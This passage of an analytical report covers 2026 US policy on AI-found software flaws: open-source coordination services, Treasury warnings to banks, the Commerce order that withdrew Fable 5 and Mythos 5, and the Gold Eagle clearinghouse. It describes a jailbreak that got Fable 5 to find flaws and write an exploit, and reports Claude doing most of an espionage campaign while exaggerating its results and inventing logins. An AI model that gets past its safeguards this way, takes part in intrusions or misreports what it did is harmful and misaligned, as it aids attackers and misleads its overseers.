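Chainguard launched Athena on 16 June with founding members that included Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. Members send in flaws they have found with Mythos Preview, OpenAI's models or other tools. According to Chainguard's *Athena*, the company then merges duplicates, traces when each flaw entered the code and builds repaired versions, which members can use for 30 days before disclosure. Security companies also receive details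 so that they can block attacks in network traffic. This could protect organisations outside Athena, such as a hospital that has no time to install the patch.

Until disclosure, though, other users of the software remain exposed unless one of those companies happens to protect them. A stolen copy of a repaired version would also reveal the flaw.

Athena had processed 20,000 findings at its launch and more than 40,000 three weeks later. Chainguard planned to start disclosing them in July but did not begin until 28 September. It estimated that coordinated disclosure might reach at most half of the affected projects, because many maintainers are unreachable, burned out or no longer involved.

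The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June to coordinate repairs with open-source projects. In March it had announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others (Linux Foundation (2026)), and one of the funds managing these grants helped start Akrites. A shared response team prepares fixes and works with each project through a single disclosure process, while maintainers decide what goes into their code. The Linux Foundation says Akrites will publish the fix itself if a critical package has no active maintainer. Athena sends Akrites any flaw that is still present in a package's latest version.

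Some developers were suspicious of Akrites. In July a contributor to a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) had heard that it would step in whenever a project failed to fix its software "fast enough". Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, pointed out in reply that this applied only to packages without an active maintainer. Another reader objected that makers of open-source operating systems already had a private list for coordinating fixes, and that a parallel process could split the community.

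The three services can also duplicate one another's work. JPMorganChase is an early user of Lightwell and a founding member of both Athena and Akrites, so a flaw its engineers find could enter three queues. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that he and the other organisers hoped to work together, and that each flaw would need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

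## April to June 2026: officials' fear that attackers would use the same AI

US officials feared that attackers would soon also have models that could find so many flaws, which would make slow repair more dangerous. They warned the heads of the country's largest banks about this on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Their public warnings over the next three months were mostly brief and general, and much of what journalists reported about the private ones came from anonymous sources. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw two newer models.

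### What the Treasury and the Federal Reserve told banks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held the April meeting at the Treasury in Washington. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News that week. He said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers to make sure they knew about them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

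Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended the meeting. The sources said Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos Preview and similar models. Some thought Powell's presence showed concern for the whole financial system, separate from the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

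Neither Hassett nor the anonymous sources mentioned an actual attack using such a model. None of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems, though one browser exploit would have let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own plan. Both accounts could be true, since one of Claims Journal's sources said the company had briefed senior officials before the launch.

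Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports from anonymous sources that financial institutions had also warned officials that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve's own payment systems. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle that full volume if Fedwire failed. Banks had already been working on fallbacks with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve for years, but Mythos Preview made the concern more urgent.

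At a Treasury roundtable on 27 April, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged the stir the model had caused in banking and asked whether regulators had set reasonable and effective expectations, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed’s Bowman outlines 3 steps*. The Treasury Department's official summary, *AI Innovation Series* (2026), does not name the model, but says participants wanted to use AI against "increasingly sophisticated AI-enabled cyber attacks by transnational threat actors". Most participants came from banks, insurers and technology firms, so that description of the threat may not be the Treasury's own.

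By 20 May the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) again attributes this to anonymous sources, who said that the banks needed time to strengthen their systems and that examiners were still in touch with them. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorganChase, said on television that his bank had "hundreds of people doing it full time". The pause would make sense if the banks were short of skilled staff, as the open-source projects were.

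### What officials said in public

Bessent mainly praised Mythos Preview in his first public remarks about it. *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (Curtis, 2026) reports that, at a Wall Street Journal event on 14 April, he called the model "a step function change in abilities" that would help keep the United States ahead of China. He put the American lead at only three to six months. If he was right, Chinese developers might have comparable models by the autumn, and banks had little time to prepare.

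Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said on 13 April that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that open-weight models from China would follow a year to 18 months later. His remarks appear in Nextgov/FCW's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026).

Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, coordinates cybersecurity policy. On 15 April, at a conference in Washington held by the news outlet Semafor, he called Mythos Preview "the model right now that everyone's talking about" and said that AI in general was becoming more sophisticated. He did not directly answer questions about whether Anthropic should distribute the model widely. *White House cyber director says more digital executive orders coming 'soon'* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that he was "very worried" about attacks from Iran, with which the United States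 was at war, but he did not link that worry to the model. He also asked Congress for a long extension of the 2015 information-sharing act, which shields companies from liability when they share threat data.

Six days later Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Pete Ricketts asked how he would prepare the Federal Reserve for models like Mythos Preview "if used in the wrong hands". Warsh replied that AI gave America a huge head start but carried "real risks", and that the central bank had to be "on the front end of it", according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). On 15 July, after taking office, Warsh was more direct about attackers and named a cyber attack by a foreign country or terrorist group as his most immediate concern, according to Roland's *US Fed's Warsh says most instant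 concern is cyber attack* (2026).

Bessent also faced pressure from Congress. A letter to him dated 3 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), raised concerns that models such as Mythos "could supercharge" attackers' ability to find and exploit flaws, and asked what the Treasury was doing to protect the financial sector. Later that month, at the Economic Club of New York, Bessent said he thought about AI every day and was trying to balance innovation with safety while keeping the lead over China.

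CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) gave the plainest warning on 22 June in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), issued jointly with agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It says that frontier models will transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, and David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity director, signed for the United States.

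The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that attackers already use AI to work faster, and that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The agencies name no model, describe no incident and give no figures. They recommend disconnecting systems that do not need to be online, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, controlling who has access, and rehearsing for a breach, and they acknowledge that this advice is not new. They say late patches are especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles, such as the invented water utility's control-room display. The statement came 20 days after Trump signed the executive order, so it could not have prompted the order.

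### Evidence that attackers were using AI

Anthropic and the security company Mandiant had already published more specific evidence. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that a group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

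Anthropic detected the campaign on its own service, which is strong evidence that attackers were using AI. But the group relied largely on standard tools, so the case is better evidence of how much of an attack AI could automate than of its ability to find zero-days. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented login details. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could do little to check the percentage or the link to China. Such reports also can't show how common attackers' use of AI is, because AI companies can't see what attackers do with open-weight models on the attackers' own computers.

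*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients. Mandiant found malicious programs that consulted language models while running, and one that looked for AI tools on the victim's computer. But Kutscher writes that the company did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and badly run systems. These findings predate Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so they can't rule out a change in the spring of 2026.

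Software flaws were nevertheless the most common way in, used to begin 32% of the intrusions, compared with 11% for phone calls that tricked employees. In about two-thirds of cases, attackers first got in by other means, which finding and fixing flaws faster would not have prevented.

Mandiant's most widely repeated finding was that the average time-to-exploit had fallen to an estimated minus seven days, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Google's researchers had measured 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. AI is unlikely to explain most of this fall, because nearly all of it happened before AI agents had found more than a few real flaws in widely used software.

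An average of minus seven days is also possible when attackers usually strike after a patch exists. If they exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is minus seven days, but a quick update would have protected users from nine of the ten. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, so it doesn't measure how likely attackers are to use a typical flaw.

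Some claims about speed went far beyond this evidence. In its account of a June panel in Washington, the Internet Governance Project (2026) writes that models like Mythos Preview had shortened the time between finding a flaw and weaponizing it to "mere seconds", but it gives no measurements. In Anthropic's best-known example, the engineers waited until the next morning for their exploit.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

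Zero-day attacks are the best reason for defenders to find flaws first, because no patch exists when the attacks begin. Cairncross described the policy this way in September, telling a conference that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported. That time is useful only if defenders use it to find the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found.

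Suppose a defender finds 200 flaws in a large program, an attacker finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The attacker has found 15% of the defender's flaws. If the attacker has also found 15% of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 1,000 (200 × 150 ÷ 30). Together the two searches found 320 different flaws, so about 680 are still unknown to both sides. After the defender fixes all 200, the attacker can still use 120 of the 150 it found.

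If the lists had 120 flaws in common instead, the same calculation would give a total of only 250. Fixing the defender's 200 would then remove 120 of the attacker's flaws and leave 30. Searching first protects a program much better in this case, but delaying repairs is also more dangerous because the attacker already knows 60% of the flaws waiting for repair, compared with 15% in the first case.

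The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Real searchers tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If two teams divide the code between them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

Even a thorough search may leave a program open to attack, because an attacker needs only one flaw. If a program has ten flaws and each side has an 80% chance of finding any given one, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that only the attacker finds a particular flaw, and an 83% chance that this happens with at least one of the ten. If the defender's chance of finding each flaw rises to 95%, the risk falls to 34%. A defender with the same model as the attacker should do better than these figures suggest, because both would tend to miss the same flaws. This is a good argument for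 giving defenders early access to the strongest models.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people found the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, published at Harvard, put the rate at 15–20% a year.

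RAND studied flaws from a private stock of exploits, whose owners had reason to keep the ones that others were unlikely to find. The Harvard study looked for duplicate reports of flaws in browsers, Android and other heavily searched software. If rediscoveries came evenly through the year, someone else would find about 1.4% of flaws within 90 days at RAND's rate and 4–5% at Harvard's. These rates help explain why a 90-day disclosure deadline once seemed safe.

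The evidence on AI models is less systematic. The duplicate reports to Linux maintainers and the withdrawn Firefox entries at Pwn2Own suggest more overlap but don't show how often it occurs. In June, Anthropic made a more direct comparison to defend itself against the US government, in which several other models found the same flaws as its newest one.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

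At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so Glasswing's partners presumably kept access to Mythos Preview.

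The government used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use in countries such as Russia and China (15 CFR 744.22) and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology (50 USC 4817(b)(1)).

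Lawfare considered export law a plausible basis for the order, at least on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises more doubts. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered nearly all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. But users of Fable 5 see only its answers, never its code or the numbers that make up the model, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign developers can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

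The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It later said the order came after the government saw a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that these findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users dangerous abilities were imminent.

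Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the official explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said no other departments had formally reviewed the order, and that the law did not require them to.

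Anthropic objected on the day of the order. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It also said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release any new models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

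In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop also wrote that the abilities in the Amazon report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. The tests suggest that different models can find the same flaw when pointed at the same code, but they provide little evidence of how often an attacker and a defender would choose that code independently.

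The result counters the claim that this jailbreak had released something new, but it doesn't rule out a worse one. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5, restricted by safeguards, and Anthropic expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A ban on foreigners was poorly suited to that problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

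In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests, which made Fable 5 less useful to defenders. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said that the department assesses such risks at this center.

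Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and said it would take part in the new clearinghouse. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others can learn the technique. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work.

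Critics objected to how the government had acted. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The Internet Governance Project quoted cybersecurity experts who considered it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

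At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the executive order's process was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process.

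## June and July 2026: the executive order and the launch of Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its newest models. The order fills three pages of the Federal Register, but only one sentence, section 2(d), deals with the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The rest covers the defence of government networks, early government access to AI models, and the prosecution of criminals who use AI.

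### Section 2(d), phrase by phrase

Trump gave the job to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, "in consultation with" the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Bessent had to ask for their views but did not have to follow them. The Treasury, best known for taxes and government debt, was therefore in charge of the work, even though the NSA and CISA employed most of the government's specialists in it.

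Bessent had 30 days, until 2 July, and no new money. Section 5 makes the order depend on funds that Congress provides, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for a clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The agencies therefore probably had to build on an existing reporting system.

The clearinghouse works "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". That description doesn't mention software vendors and open-source maintainers, who write most patches, though the White House had brought in open-source groups by the launch. No company has to join, report a flaw or install a patch. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent at a hearing on 3 June that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary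 cyber callout* (2026).

The clearinghouse's first task is to coordinate scanning so that teams do not all search the same code. Suppose hospitals and utilities depend on 100 open-source packages, and five teams can each scan 20 of them in a month. If the teams divide the list, they cover all 100. If each team picks 20 at random, about 33 packages go unscanned, and if all five pick the 20 best-known packages, 80 go unscanned. Some repetition is useful, because a second team with a different model may find flaws that the first missed. A sensible plan would cover the whole list once and the most important packages several times, but the order contains no rule for choosing the most important ones.

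The clearinghouse also "discovers and validates" vulnerabilities, so it has to look for flaws as well as receive reports. Despite the name "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", the sentence covers all software vulnerabilities, whether a person, a fuzzer or an AI model found them.

Its last task is to coordinate and prioritise repairs and the "distribution of vulnerability patches". This includes the 112 days between the image library's release and the invented hospital's update, which made up most of the hospital's delay. A clearinghouse that knew which products contained the library could alert the maker of the scan viewer on the first day and advise the hospital to block outside image files in the meantime, but it could not make the company work faster or find the hospital another technician.

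Other parts of section 2 might help with that. Trump told CISA to help small operators get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. He also told officials to look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection and to hire more security specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. It had hired just ten employees by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

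### Early access to models, and prosecutions

Section 3 sets up a way for the government to examine powerful models before their release. It applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. Trump gave the agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests and choose the threshold, and let the director of the NSA decide which models pass it.

A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. Under the order's wording, the government gets access before those partners do, though Defense One describes this as access before public release. If the scheme had existed in the spring and Anthropic had joined it, officials could have had Mythos Preview for up to 30 days before Project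 Glasswing's partners did, and could have helped to select them. Schneier and Lie had objected that Anthropic chose the partners alone.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority for such requirements, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws, on exports, against Anthropic ten days later. Defense One overstates the clause when it writes that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing or approval requirements.

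The order also doesn't explain what happens if the government is still worried after 30 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would risk legal and financial retaliation.

In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The section creates no new crimes and relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. A researcher who uses a model to read the image library's public code does not break into anything, but testing the doctored file on a hospital's live system without permission could be a crime, and the section has no exception for good intentions.

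### What changed between the drafts

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

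Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the full text of the unsigned draft and cites a Politico report that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser until March, spoke to Trump the evening before. Sacks reportedly argued that government reviews could slow American companies down and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. But Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to him in favour of the order and of more oversight.

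The draft would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days, and the signed order reduced this to 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls this the only substantive difference. According to the Brennan Center, media reports suggest that Sacks dropped his opposition after the change. The draft already contained the clause on licensing, and section 2(d) is identical in both versions. The dispute that delayed the order was about access to models, and none of the reported objections concerned the clearinghouse.

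Bessent described the change differently when he answered Warner's objection at the Senate hearing. He said the only difference was that the deadline for creating the clearinghouse had fallen from 90 days to 30, FedScoop reports. But the leaked draft already set a 30-day deadline. Bessent may have confused that deadline with the period for access to models, or been thinking of an older draft. Warner remembered a version that was "stronger than strictly voluntary", which does not match the leaked draft either.

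### The launch on 14 July

The White House announced Gold Eagle 42 days after Trump signed the order and 12 days after the deadline. It did not say when Bessent formed the clearinghouse, but it said Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities, so he may have formed it by the deadline and waited to publicise it. The announcement contains no figures for reports or patches. The White House credited open-source groups and infrastructure companies with building the system using the government's existing powers and resources.

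Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and a senior White House official who spoke anonymously gave more detail on a call with reporters that day. Later statements from CISA and from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, filled some of the remaining gaps. The following division of work is based on the call and those statements.

| Who | Known role in Gold Eagle |
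|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads and houses the clearinghouse |
| National cyber director | Advises the Treasury; presented the scheme to the press |
| CISA | Advises the Treasury and helps run the clearinghouse |
| NSA and Defense Department | Advise and support the Treasury |
| Software Engineering Institute | Runs the reporting platform, VINCE, with the government |
| CERT/CC | Receives the sorted reports and may coordinate disclosure |
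| Industry and government engineers | Rank the flaws and work on repairs |

CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* says the Treasury manages the daily work, but the White House announcement does not assign that role to anyone. Eight days after the launch, Charfoos and colleagues were still advising companies to watch for the name of an agency that would administer the programme.

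### How a report moves through the system

If a researcher finds the flaw in the invented image library after the launch and sends it to Gold Eagle, the report enters through VINCE, which accepts submissions from anyone. CERT/CC was already using VINCE to coordinate disclosures, so the new part is the capacity to handle far more reports. CyberScoop wrongly describes VINCE as a new platform and calls it "VINTS", as does The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

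Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that VINCE would next "use automation and AI to analyze and prioritize reports" before passing them to CERT/CC. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August also lists validation and deduplication, so if four other people have reported the missing size check, the system should merge their reports with the researcher's.

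These statements all leave out how the system checks whether a flaw is real. It could build the library, open the doctored file and test for the overflow, or an AI model could read the report and the code. The method matters because the Firefox search, which ran the program, had produced fewer false alarms than the curl scan, which apparently relied on reading the code.

A team of engineers from industry and government then ranks the flaw and works on a repair, the senior official told reporters. The library's maintainers can judge how serious the image flaw is, but they may not know that a hospital's scan viewer and a water utility's control-room display use the library, or that a foreign intelligence service has been attacking utilities. A national clearinghouse could supply that knowledge, and the engineers could use it to move the flaw up the queue. The government has not published the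 team's ranking criteria.

Next, Gold Eagle has to tell the right people about the flaws without telling attackers. The Record reports that on launch day its administrators were still creating a secure way to distribute them, so the clearinghouse was collecting unpatched flaws before that system was ready. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the White House had not disclosed how long findings would stay among participants, or whether a software company could warn customers outside the programme. If the maker of the scan viewer took part but the hospital did not, the company might have to keep quiet while the hospital went on using a program the company knew to be unsafe.

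Ruggiero said that CERT/CC receives the sorted reports "for potential coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The White House official said the engineers would also help fix flaws, but did not say who would write the code. The library's maintainers would still have to accept any patch, and product makers and operators would have to install it. Mayer Brown found no indication of what, if anything, they would have to promise.

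### The models and the companies

The senior official said that closed models, which only their developers can copy or run freely, would be used to search for flaws. The official named Anthropic's Mythos as one of them, and the press reports mention no others. It is unclear from the reports whether the official meant Mythos Preview or the newer Mythos 5, or whether Anthropic, the government or another company would run the searches.

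The White House has not named the companies that take part. Anthropic is the clearest case because it committed in writing on 30 June to "participate in the interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse". It did so in its announcement that the government had lifted the restrictions on its models, where it also promised government testers early access, staff and computing power. The company may have made some of these promises to end the dispute, although it had already offered in April to help the authorities with security.

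OpenAI supported the order, which its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called "an important step forward", GovCIO Media & Research reports. But launch coverage in The Record, CyberScoop and Cybersecurity Dive mentions no commitment from OpenAI to join the clearinghouse. Findings from OpenAI's models could still reach Gold Eagle, since anyone may submit a report. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the industry services Akrites and Athena include participants in both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and those services might pass flaws on to Gold Eagle.

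### Why Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 act

The researcher who reports the image flaw takes little legal risk, because the library's code is public. A bank that scans its own systems and reports 50 serious flaws takes more, because it gives the government a list of its weaknesses. A regulator might ask why the bank had not fixed them, and customers might sue if attackers later used one. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a warning of this kind from a cybersecurity lawyer. The bank's lawyers may find it safest to fix the flaws quietly, which would leave other banks with the same software unprotected.

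The 2015 information-sharing act reduces this risk. It covers descriptions of security vulnerabilities as well as information about attacks. If a company shares this information as the act prescribes, the act protects the company from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts the information from public records requests, and limits how regulators can use it against the company. The act does not excuse a company for failing to secure its systems.

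Trump could not have included the same protection from lawsuits in his order, because a president can direct agencies but only Congress can take away people's right to sue. Section 5 of the order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Without that protection, a voluntary scheme has no way to overcome a company's reluctance to report, since it can't compel reports.

Gold Eagle depended on an act that Congress had extended in February only until 30 September, 78 days after the launch. The administration wanted a ten-year extension. Without an extension, the senior official told reporters, "this effort is fundamentally challenged."

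### What connects the order to AI discovery

Trump's order gives only a general reason, that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions overloaded maintainers, the bankers' meeting or a particular model. The case that AI vulnerability discovery prompted Gold Eagle therefore depends on officials' statements elsewhere, the sequence of events, and what journalists learned about the drafting.

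The most direct statements come from the press call, where Cairncross said that Gold Eagle was "by concept and design" a way to coordinate the repair of flaws found by AI. The senior official said that people scanning their systems with new technology had produced a "step function change" in the scale of discovery. Both were explaining the purpose of a scheme they were responsible for, and CISA used similar language in August when it described the reports as "AI-enabled". But Cairncross and the official spoke six weeks after Trump signed the order, and they had a programme to promote. The official also named Mythos as a tool that Gold Eagle would use, not as the reason for creating it.

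Reporting from before the signing fills part of that gap. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between Bessent and Cairncross while the order was being written. According to its anonymous sources, Bessent thought Cairncross was responding too slowly to Mythos Preview and to the risks for infrastructure and the financial system. They also said Bessent had taken an unusually large role in shaping the policy. This connects Mythos Preview to Bessent, who ended up in charge of the clearinghouse. The sources may have favoured one side, but their account only makes sense if both sides were arguing about the response to Mythos.

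Anthropic's account matches this. On 30 June it said that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the order's approach, which puts the start around 21 April, two weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. It listed the Treasury and the national cyber director's office among those involved. Anthropic benefits from appearing influential, though. Its statement is also about the order as a whole, so the discussions may have been mainly about access to models. OpenAI said in its April cybersecurity action plan that it had drawn on conversations with federal and state security experts, but the plan doesn't show that those experts used OpenAI's advice in the order.

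The expansion of Project Glasswing can't have prompted the clearinghouse, because section 2(d) of the order was already in its final form when Trump cancelled the May ceremony. Trump signed the order hours after Anthropic announced the expansion, according to CyberScoop. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, points out that the two came in the same week and calls the order "a policy reaction to a capability disclosure." The more relevant interval is the 44 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the cancelled ceremony.

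The administration may have acted less suddenly than even that interval suggests. The Daily Beast, relaying Politico, reports that officials had known about the model since February, and that its release in April set off a scramble inside the administration. Officials could have begun work before the public knew about the model. Cairncross also said on 15 April that more executive orders were coming, but he did not link them to Mythos Preview.

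The choice of the Treasury is stronger evidence of the link with Anthropic. An ordinary programme for software flaws would belong at CISA. The Treasury makes more sense if the plan grew out of the 7 April meeting with bank chiefs and the banks' fears for the payment system. Cybersecurity Dive gives another possible reason, that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos Preview. But American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners.

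Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave a different explanation when a congressman asked why CISA was not in charge. According to FedScoop, he said that people who use AI for attacks mostly want money and that Bessent had legal powers that the Department of Homeland Security lacked. His answer still makes AI the reason for the Treasury's role, but it refers to attackers' use of AI rather than the models that were finding flaws for defenders.

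Journalists and lawyers mostly agree that new models prompted the order. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributed the draft in May to concern about systems like Mythos, and the Brennan Center calls Mythos's release "part of the motivation". Cybersecurity Dive describes Gold Eagle as a response to the surge in flaws and the strain on the people who handle them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most cite nothing beyond the public events, and several attended the same briefings or read the same leaks.

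There is less evidence for OpenAI's part. Defense One writes that GPT-5.5-Cyber "further heightened concerns in Washington", but names no official who said so. OpenAI released the first preview of that model on 7 May, a month after Bessent had summoned the bankers and two weeks before the planned signing. The release could have convinced officials that Anthropic's model was not a special case, but they were already working on the problem by then.

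### Other possible causes

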